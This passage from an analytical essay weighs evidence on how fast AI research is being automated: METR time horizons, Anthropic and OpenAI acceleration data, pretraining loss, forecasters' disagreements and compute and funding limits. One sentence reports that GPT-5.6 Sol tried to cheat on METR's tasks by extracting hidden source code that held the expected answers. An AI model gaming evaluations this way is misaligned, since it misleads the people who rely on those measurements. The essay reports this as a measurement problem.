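A list of gaps that have closed is a biased sample, though, because it leaves out those still open, such as learning a job over several months. The gaps in Patel's list also closed in mathematics, where training can reward a right answer automatically, and research judgement has no such grader. Anthropic's models did improve within months on the company's test of choosing what to try next, which is some evidence that judgement can improve anyway.

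Patel thinks AI research has its own ways to grade results. Cindy Wu objects that somebody has to define a good metric before AI can optimize for it, and that turning vague aims into metrics AI can't game is most of the work. Patel replies that a model's success at predicting unseen text is already a good metric. Others might be how fast a model masters an unfamiliar video game, or how soon one trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He also funded a study of public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, which found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. The data improved mainly because researchers filtered it and added artificial text, and machine-learning researchers can do both without expertise in another field.

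This is a good answer to half of the objection. How well a model predicts unseen text is easy to measure, but measuring it for a full-sized model requires training one, which might cost hundreds of millions of dollars. AI can't learn from thousands of attempts at that price, so it has to learn from small experiments and use the kind of judgement in question to decide which results will hold up at full size.

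### Greenblatt's revisions

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has moved his forecasts in both directions. He had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a time horizon of eight hours on METR's tasks by August, but GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes. Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the horizon was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024. Progress was somewhat faster than usual, but the absence of very large jumps made the earliest dates look less likely.

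By April 2026 he had moved the other way, raising his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30% in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. Several models in a row had performed better than he expected. He had also expected time horizons on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but they were about twenty times as long.

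He didn't go higher because of the results of his own trials. On two huge software projects, AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful human work, but on a hard AI research task it made only about a week's progress because it was poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue. He thought AI's judgement was improving substantially more slowly than its other skills, and that at the current rate it was at least several years from matching top experts' research judgement. But he added that it might not need to match them, because extremely fast AI engineers with mediocre judgement would still speed up research a lot if people supplied the ideas.

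Greenblatt's April revision may have been too small. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, well below METR's central estimate.

### How much of the disagreement is about definitions

Other forecasts are decades slower. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports when a panel expected AI to beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040.

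Some of the gap comes from people forecasting different things. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists several events that "timelines" can refer to, from the first AI with a certain ability to the point where human decisions no longer matter. An AI could become a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and still do worse than lawyers or accountants at their jobs for years afterwards. Cotra warned in April that when powerful AI seems only a few years away, changing the definition can easily double or triple the forecast time remaining.

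But definitions can't explain most of the gap. Lifland and colleagues also forecast AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks, which is roughly as demanding as the panel's milestone, and they give it a 35–65% chance before 2028. That was less than 14 months away when they published. Triple it and the date is still only mid-2030. ("Every occupation" is stricter than "virtually all tasks", since a single stubborn profession could delay the panel's date, though probably not by twenty years.)

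Timing may explain some of the rest. The panel answered in April and May, before AI solved its first Millennium Prize problem and before METR reported on Anthropic. Patel's own forecast was also much later then. The larger disagreement is probably over the feedback loop. Two people who agree about everything AI does today can still make forecasts decades apart if only one of them thinks *r* is high enough for the loop to accelerate.

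Even people who expect the loop to work disagree about when it will. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. An earlier sign would be a model that trains its successor from start to finish. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) predicted in May that this could happen within a year or two, at least for models behind the frontier.

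## Whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to open-ended work

People who expect a plateau and people who expect a runaway feedback loop both accept that AI is extremely good at work a computer can grade. They disagree about work that nobody can grade quickly, such as deciding which experiment to run or whether a strange result means anything. If skill at checkable tasks carries over to this work, ordinary progress will eventually remove the need for people to direct research. Otherwise, people will keep directing it until somebody finds another way to train models to do so.

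Both views predict a gap between the two kinds of work in 2026, so finding one is weak evidence for either. We would learn more from whether the gap shrinks as models get better at checkable tasks, but few tests have run long enough to show that.

### METR's update of November 2026

METR published the most relevant test on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer tasks, and some that call for judgement, to the set METR uses to measure time horizons. On tasks a computer can score, the growth in horizons has not slowed. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

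The models did much worse on the judgement tasks. One task was to design new evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers then scored. Designing evaluations is what these researchers do for a living, so they are good judges of whether a design is any use. They did not consider a single AI-designed evaluation useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did so less well than people. (A test like this has to treat somebody's scores as correct, so a model that noticed something the human raters had missed would lose marks for it.)

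But the models have improved at designing evaluations. A year ago METR rated their designs "clearly below the bar", and it now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". That is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the designs was useful, unless the bar is lower than usefulness. Either way, models improved within a year at a task no computer can grade, as we should expect if skill carries over. This is only one task, though, and one organisation's staff graded it. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

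In its review of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) called the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. It based this mainly on the model's results on the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. But METR still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Anthropic had the chance to edit the summary containing these judgments before METR approved it.

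### Why horizons are getting harder to measure

In April, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. Evaluators can't locate a model's 50% point without enough tasks that it fails. In May, METR added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time.

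Each attempt at a week-long task takes a skilled person a week, so evaluators have to rely more on estimates for longer tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much errors in the human completion times matter. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could really be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. The trend is therefore much more reliable than any single horizon, although the analysis couldn't rule out that METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which would bias the trend too.

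Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early growth in horizons less impressive, but it doesn't explain away the growth since GPT-5, which has all been above two hours.

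Cheating is a newer difficulty. METR (2026) found in June that its time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat, such as extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

The most serious limitation of METR's original tasks as evidence of carry-over is that they are much tidier than most jobs. They are self-contained, a program can check whether they were done correctly, and a "two-hour" task is one that takes two hours for a capable newcomer rather than for someone who already knows the project. AI performance dropped substantially when METR scored the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

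### From 50% success to reliable work

A 50% success rate is useful if someone checks the results and little is lost when an attempt fails. It is too low for work that nobody will check, such as running a payroll overnight. Such work may need a success rate of 99% or more, and the tasks an AI can complete at that rate are much shorter than those it can complete half the time.

Toby Ord proposed a simple way to estimate how much shorter. Suppose an AI agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute's worth of a task, much as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. If *h* is its 50% horizon, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is 2^(−*t*/*h*). The longest task it can complete with probability *p* is then:

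*t* = *h* × log₂(1/*p*)

The table applies this to a model with a 16-hour horizon. For comparison, the last column uses the logistic curve that METR fits to its data, with the slope that GPT-5's results imply.

| Success rate | Task length, constant failure rate | Task length, logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 2.9 hours |
| 90% | 2.4 hours | 65 minutes |
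| 99% | 14 minutes | 3.4 minutes |

The constant-failure model doesn't fit recent data very well. From GPT-5's 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, Ord's formula predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but the measured figure was about 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. The formula overestimated the 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by more. In February 2026, before correcting an error in its analysis, METR reported horizons of 14.5 hours at 50% and about an hour at 80%, where the formula predicts over four and a half hours.

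METR normally runs a model six times on each task. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every minute carried the same risk of failure, GPT-5 would have about a 63% chance of completing a 90-minute task once, but only a 7% chance of completing it six times in a row. Six successes or six failures on the same task should therefore have been rare. Some tasks were evidently easy for GPT-5 and others impossible, for reasons that had little to do with their length.

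This makes the prospects for unsupervised work better than they appear from the table. Someone would have to check everything if failures were random. But if they cluster in certain tasks, a company can hand over the other tasks without checking the results, provided it can tell beforehand which tasks are which.

Nobody has measured the 99% row directly. METR says that doing so would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could spoil the result. Ord's formula, like LeCun's argument about errors in long answers, also doesn't account for an agent's ability to notice and fix its mistakes.

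### What happens in real work at AI companies

In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But agents needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully, and they rarely did any high-level planning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

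OpenAI published a second report on 18 November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks by themselves. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models. These results are awkward for the view that all that matters is whether a computer can check the answer, because inference code can be tested and timed.

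Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data like these discredit forecasts based on time horizons. Naam finds that, at 80% success, the horizons implied by benchmark scores are 33 times as long as those in real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those in real work at Google. Another of Naam's comparisons implies that the 80% horizon in real work is about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

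The 12-minute figure is hard to interpret, though. If failure depended mainly on length, an agent that failed a fifth of 12-minute tasks would complete a three-hour task only about 4% of the time, but OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks of roughly that length. Something other than length must therefore explain many of the failures on short tasks. One possible explanation, which Naam discusses, is that some requests are impossible. If nobody could have done 15% of the tasks that employees give an agent, it would need to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall.

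Anthropic found a gap in the opposite direction. Anthropic (2026) examined conversations from November 2025, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose horizon on METR's tasks was about two hours. Claude reached 50% success at around 3.5 hours among customers who connect to it through their own software, and at around 19 hours in the chat app. Anthropic explains that users split big jobs into steps, correct Claude along the way and bring it tasks they expect to work. (Claude also judged which tasks had succeeded.)

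Real use can therefore look nine times better than a benchmark or 33 times worse, depending on what counts as a task and how much help the AI gets. Naam's stronger argument is that from June to October, OpenAI's 80% horizon in real work grew much more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart would predict. A consistent error in measuring the tasks wouldn't cause that. But employees might have given the agents harder tasks as the agents improved, which would keep the success rate down.

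### Anthropic's tests of open-ended work

Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on its staff's most open-ended coding tasks rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. In these tasks the problem has no clear specification and the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. In one case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computers. Claude found the obscure setting responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours, work that would normally have taken two to three days.

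Another Claude model graded the sessions behind the 76% figure, counting one as a success if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. Staff may also have got better at choosing what to delegate. An open-ended task can still be easy to check. Anyone could see whether the crashes had stopped, even though nobody had known what was causing them. So the 76% is good evidence that AI can cope with vague instructions, but much weaker evidence that it can tell whether a research result is important.

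Anthropic's test of research judgement comes closer to measuring the disputed skill. When researchers had gone astray, a Claude judge rated Mythos Preview's move better than theirs 64% of the time. When the researchers' move was strong, it rated models' moves better only about 20% of the time. At those rates, always following the model would beat the researchers' own choices more than half the time only if they were going astray in over two-thirds of all moments.

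A pattern like this would appear even if people and models had equally good judgement, because Anthropic sorted the moments by how well the person had done. If a model and a researcher were equally good on average and made their choices independently, the model would win 75% of the time in the half of cases where the researcher did worst, and 25% of the time in the other half. Anthropic's models scored below both figures, which suggests that they were somewhat worse than the researchers at choosing what to do next. The comparison is rough because Anthropic didn't divide the moments into equal halves.

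Hindsight probably exaggerated the contrast. The judge could see how the researcher's choice had turned out, but nobody had tried the model's suggestion. The untested suggestion therefore looked good when the researcher's path had failed and unnecessary when it had worked.

These problems matter less for the trend, because Anthropic tested successive models on the same moments where researchers had gone astray. The best model's win rate rose by 13 percentage points in five months. On a test where Anthropic fixes the goal and the measure of success in advance, Claude went from making a small training program about 3 times faster to about 52 times faster over roughly the year to April 2026. Judgement improved alongside checkable skill, but so far its improvement looks far less dramatic, although the units aren't comparable.

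### Professional and freelance work

Two benchmarks from autumn 2025 show how much results depend on the design of the test. In OpenAI's GDPval, experienced professionals compared AI's work with a person's without knowing which was which, and they rated the best model's work as good as or better than the person's nearly half the time. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, gave AI agents whole freelance projects, and the best agent completed 2.5% of them to a standard a client would accept. GDPval's tasks are well specified, whereas a freelance project can involve many files and steps that have to fit together. Models have improved a great deal since, so neither score is a guide to today's systems.

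A more recent test is GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November 2026. It has 206 tasks in eleven fields, including law, finance, chip design, biology and AI research. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026), Kan, Megalaa and colleagues report that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 16.4%. The best score was 12% when the benchmark came out at the start of the month.

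SemiAnalysis made the tasks hard so that the benchmark would remain useful for future models. Safety filters stop some models from attempting tasks in biology, cybersecurity and alignment, and answers in law and finance normally get full marks or none. The low scores therefore don't mean that AI can do only a fifth of professional work. GDPx also mixes easily checked work with work that calls for judgement, so its overall score can't show which kind the models do worse on.

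Epoch AI tried six models on its own office work, which is closer to what an employer would do. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that even the two models at the top of Epoch's capability index fell short of Epoch's standard for an employee. Doing well on benchmarks therefore isn't enough to make an AI a good colleague yet.

### What the mathematics shows

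The mathematical results of 2026 are the best evidence that AI can be original. AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) recounts that models from OpenAI and Anthropic each disproved the exponential time hypothesis in October. The hypothesis is, roughly, that the time needed to solve a certain basic kind of logic puzzle must grow exponentially with the puzzle's size. Computer scientists had based many other results on it. A system that merely repeated what seemed likely from its training text would not have found that the hypothesis was false.

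The November proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a report that AI is speeding up AI research together spooked many people in the industry, according to *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* (Kahn, 2026).

Finding a proof like this also takes some judgement. A proof checker can reject a faulty step, but it can't identify which of a hundred possible lemmas (intermediate results) is worth pursuing. A system that finds a long proof must have some way to recognise a promising direction before the finished proof confirms it. Researchers do something similar when they choose experiments, and this similarity is the best reason to expect skill in mathematics to carry over to open-ended work.

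But mathematics gives an AI advantages that most research doesn't. An AI can abandon thousands of dead ends and lose little, and it can check with certainty whether it has succeeded. People had also chosen these problems long ago and agreed that they were important. Researchers who train a full-sized model get few attempts, and may still disagree afterwards about why one worked.

Even among checkable fields, skill carries over unevenly. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but scored 164 on its software engineering index, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. The gap is only three points, and Astra still had the highest score overall. But leading in mathematics didn't make Astra the best at programming, so it would be strange to assume that it makes a model good at choosing research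 directions.

### Results that should change people's minds

The evidence suggests that some skill carries over to open-ended work. Models have improved at designing evaluations and choosing the next step in research, neither of which has an automatic grader. But they are still well short of what unsupervised research would need, and two trends, each covering a year or less, are not enough to predict when they will get there.

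If AI gets much better at checkable tasks but its research judgement doesn't improve, people who expect it to acquire judgement like any other skill should become much less confident. At the pace METR currently measures, time horizons on checkable tasks will grow another tenfold in about a year. If METR's staff still find AI-designed evaluations useless at the end of 2027, and models still beat researchers in only about 20% of the cases where the researcher chose well, then the carry-over from checkable tasks to research judgement is very weak.

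People who expect humans to keep doing the work that requires judgement should change their minds if METR's researchers start using AI-designed evaluations as often as their colleagues' evaluations. An AI company might reach that point by paying experts to grade thousands of designs and training a model on the grades. The skill wouldn't have carried over from checkable tasks, so critics could fairly say they were right about how models learn, but the result would still undermine the prediction that people will keep the work.

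The most decisive experiment would be an improved version of Anthropic's test. Researchers would pick moments at random, regardless of how well the person had done, and carry out both the person's choice and the model's. Experts who didn't know which was which would compare the results. If the model won half the time on projects lasting months, it would be hard to argue that research judgement was out of AI's reach. If it kept losing by a wide margin while its horizon on checkable tasks grew from weeks to months, the case for a long period of human-directed automation would be much stronger.

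## Whether AI-assisted research can outrun limits on compute, power and money

Even an AI with excellent research judgement would have to test its ideas, which takes computing power, electricity and money. Shortages of these could therefore slow progress, however good AI becomes at research. People who doubt this think AI will learn to get more out of the same chips faster than the shortages worsen. The best evidence comes from two sets of figures published in November 2026, one about Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Both seem to show AI speeding up its own development, but both also have a more ordinary explanation.

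### METR's measurements at Anthropic

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power used for training, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

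The main measurement METR could publish uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR counts models from all developers, the figure drops to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its speed-up. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case including the rivals' scores may make the lower figure misleading.

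Anthropic's public estimate was lower. In a document published in August, it said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) reports that the private version of the document put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

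The cause of the speed-up matters more here than its exact size. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Cotra points out that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI. Anthropic told METR that the redacted information could help other developers go faster.

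One rival explanation, from *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous blogger's page of comments, is that Anthropic may simply have got a one-off benefit from reasoning models a year after OpenAI did. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced them. Anthropic's progress didn't speed up then, but roughly doubled in speed in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's doubling, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough.

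A single big model may also be distorting the trend. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a sudden jump with Claude Mythos, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, also fits well. Growth would still have accelerated, but by less. Mowshowitz adds that the public models alone could be read as showing only a jump, but that the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out.

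METR's judgement deserves more weight than the bloggers' because its staff saw the redacted evidence. The next year should help to settle the matter. If Anthropic was catching up with a known method, its progress should continue at about the new speed, but if AI is driving the acceleration, the speed should keep rising.

### Faster researchers still wait for chips

METR also reported no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Unfortunately, Anthropic redacted that analysis too, and it bears directly on whether limits on compute, power and money will slow research.

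Computing power for experiments is the obvious candidate for a bottleneck. O’Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, argues that engineers with AI can write and debug a test in hours instead of days, but still have to wait for cluster time, power and clean data.

Anthropic may have dealt with the queue by giving its researchers more hardware. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

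progress ∝ *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45

where *L* is research labour, human or AI, and *C* is the computing power for research. If AI makes researchers *K* times as productive, they have *K* times as many ideas to test, and the company has a strong incentive to provide *K* times the computing power. Progress then speeds up *K*-fold, with 55% of the effect (on a logarithmic scale) coming from labour and 45% from chips. Applied to METR's figure, this splits AI's 80% of the acceleration into 44% for AI and 36% for computing power.

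METR's confident statement about training compute doesn't contradict this, because experiments are a separate use of the chips. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, quotes an Anthropic researcher who is "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". According to the summary, the argument's main weakness is Tadepalli's assumption that each extra unit of computing power costs the same as the last. If the cost rises steeply, Anthropic would have bought less computing power and AI would deserve more of the credit. But the cost would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling to bring AI's share back to 80%.

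It is also reasonable to credit AI with the whole 80% over the past year, since the extra chips were only worth buying because AI had produced more ideas to test. But the acceleration may have needed a growing supply of chips, which matters for forecasting. METR may have seen no bottleneck because Anthropic could keep buying more.

How much a fixed supply of chips would hold back research depends on how well labour can substitute for experiments. In Tadepalli's formula, enough labour can make up for any shortage. A stricter alternative is Amdahl's formula, which treats experiments as the 45% of the work that AI can't speed up:

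| Research labour | Speed of progress if labour can replace experiments | Speed of progress under Amdahl's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as much | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 10 times as much | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 100 times as much | 13 | 2.2 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 2.2 |

The two columns give similar results at first but very different ones later. For Anthropic, Cotra estimates a tenfold increase in labour and algorithmic progress two to three times as fast, which falls between the columns. So we can't tell from today's evidence whether AI research is close to a limit or far from one.

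AI might also let researchers learn more from the same compute by reducing the number of wasted experiments. It can catch a bug before a run starts or stop a run that is clearly failing, and it might find ways to answer a question with a smaller model. But a company still has to run large experiments to check whether the results of small ones hold at full size.

### OpenAI's loss record

OpenAI's evidence is its models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly they predict text. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss on a token is 1.39 if the model gave it a 25% chance and 0.69 if the model gave it a 50% chance.

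OpenAI published the loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on some of its own code kept out of training. Writing for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

Scaling laws alone would predict that steady growth in computing power brings smaller and smaller improvements. With the exponent of 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues found, fourfold growth each year removes about 6.7% of the remaining loss, which is a drop of 0.20 from a loss of 3.0 but only 0.13 from a loss of 2.0. If fourfold annual growth had produced OpenAI's earlier decline, a decline 7.1 times as steep would require annual growth of roughly 19,000-fold. Nobody has enough chips for that, so something other than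 steady scaling must have changed.

OpenAI's progress may simply have come from fixing its pretraining. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and says that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research producing results at once. On this account, OpenAI released the benefits of ordinary human research in one burst and then used its idle computing power.

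The two lines imply that loss fell by about 0.08 from 2022 to February 2026 and by about 0.12 in the next nine months. That is a fall of 0.20 in a little over four years, or just under 0.05 a year. This average is about twice the rate before February 2026, while the rate for the last nine months alone is about seven times as high. If gw is right, loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has caught up.

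The measurement is also in doubt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of code. OpenAI also changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the later tokens were longer, each would be harder to predict, and the record would understate the early progress.

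Even an accurate loss record misses much of what makes models useful. OpenAI's loss barely changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while its models improved greatly. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 have about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining and so doesn't affect the loss. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's loss curve in December, lists missing such gains as one drawback of basing limits on loss.

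This year the mismatch has reversed. OpenAI's loss has broken from its trend, but two broad capability indexes have not broken from theirs. To explain the gap, METR hypothesised in a research note on 5 December that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Nobody yet knows how much of the improvement in pretraining will turn into better work.

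Neither of the two mundane explanations accounts for both companies' results, which slightly strengthens the case for AI-driven acceleration. A late start on reasoning models can't explain a fall in pretraining loss, nor can OpenAI's catching up on pretraining explain Anthropic's benchmark scores. But two companies can easily have good luck for different reasons.

### Naam's case against a runaway loop

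In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), technology writer Ramez Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but argues that this feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Maintaining the current pace takes exponentially more resources, ideas get harder to find, and better AI may be needed just to keep progress from slowing.

Suppose, in a much simpler model than Naam's, that each improvement in AI leads to a further improvement *g* times as large. The total effect is then 1 + *g* + *g*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *g*) if *g* is below 1. The feedback sustains itself only if *g* reaches 1. If it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, *g* is between 0.1 and 0.2, and the feedback makes progress only 11% to 25% faster.

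When Naam published this in September, he based it partly on the absence of any sign of runaway acceleration. METR's report has weakened that point. If AI alone has sped up Anthropic's progress 1.7-fold, as Lifland and colleagues inferred, *g* is about 0.4, which is at least twice any value in Naam's range but well short of 1. At the low end of what METR considers plausible, AI's contribution is only about 1.2-fold, which makes *g* about 0.17, as Naam would expect.

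So METR's finding doesn't refute Naam's main claim, although *g* could be higher than these figures imply if last year's improvements haven't had their full effect yet. It could also rise as AI takes over more of the work. IFP, a Washington think tank, takes a similar view. It finds evidence of rapid progress towards automated AI research, but says it is much less clear how far such automation would accelerate AI.

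Cotra is far more worried than Naam about a runaway loop, but they agree about diminishing returns. As the easy ideas run out, AI's help has to keep increasing just to maintain the new pace, because the human workforce grows at about its old rate. They disagree about whether AI will improve quickly enough to provide that help.

Naam expects "incredibly rapid" progress by the standards of nearly any other technology, and admits that he may be underestimating AI, as other forecasters have. His argument is evidence against explosive progress, but it only weakly supports a plateau.

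### Chips, electricity and Anthropic's accounts

If research does need ever more chips, the supply of chips may limit it. Epoch AI estimated in early 2025 that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips was growing about 2.3-fold a year, while training compute for the largest models has grown about fourfold a year. If both rates continued, the share of Nvidia's computing power used by the largest training run would grow ninefold in four years. That share can't rise indefinitely, so training compute could eventually grow no faster than the supply.

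Electricity supply is slower to expand. American power plants that opened in 2023 had typically applied for a grid connection about five years earlier, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. AI companies can avoid some of that wait by installing their own gas turbines, but they also have to wait for turbines to be delivered.

Anthropic's accounts show about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026).

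In August 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimated that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion. At that price, $895 billion would buy at most 15 to 18 gigawatts, and less once Anthropic had paid for the electricity. The International Energy Agency projected in 2025 that the average power use of all the world's data centres would rise by about 60 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030. Anthropic's plans alone could account for a quarter of that increase, so either the projection was much too low or some of the capacity will arrive late.

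Anthropic had $17 billion in revenue in the third quarter, or $68 billion at an annual rate. Its commitments equal 13 years of revenue at that rate. Paying them evenly over ten years would cost about $90 billion a year, more than its current annual revenue. The commitments make sense only if revenue keeps growing very fast.

So far it has. Third-quarter revenue was twelve times that of a year earlier, but quarterly growth fell from about 144% to about 47%. If quarterly growth stayed at about 47%, revenue would still grow 4.7-fold in a year. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports the same growth in 2025 for the leading AI companies combined, excluding Google's Gemini. It puts their growth in early 2026 at an annualised eightfold, and notes that more revenue means more money for compute.

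The losses look less alarming than the commitments. Anthropic's operating loss was $567 million, about 3% of revenue, and the company blamed it mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. A company pays extra for short-term capacity when demand exceeds what its long-term contracts can supply, so the loss suggests a shortage of chips more than weak demand. The net loss of $23.3 billion was mostly an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares.

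### How a fall in investment would reach the models

If investors lost confidence in 2027, data centres that were nearly finished would still open, so computing power would keep growing for a while. But AI companies would find it harder to raise money for the next round of construction, and lenders would charge more. The main effect on training might not arrive until 2028 or later.

Research inside the companies would probably suffer first. The same chips can serve customers, train new models or run experiments, but only serving customers brings in money straight away. A company short of cash could raise its prices, postpone its largest training run and give researchers less time on the chips, and customers might notice little for months. Some companies would resist cutting research. In a post quoted in the introduction to Naam's essay, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown ranks automating AI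 research well above making models that sell.

How much a funding crash would slow AI progress depends on whether research labour can replace experiments. If it can, AI researchers could make up for much of the missing hardware, and the crash could be a small setback. If it can't, the shortage of money would stop the acceleration even though AI had become an excellent researcher, and the slowdown could last years.

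A crash in AI shares is poor evidence that AI has reached a technical limit. Investors can withdraw because competition has wiped out profits, even if each new model is still much better than the last. At a technical limit, companies would keep buying more computing power but get much less improvement from it than earlier models had led them to expect. Investors who noticed this would also withdraw, so a crash might soon follow.

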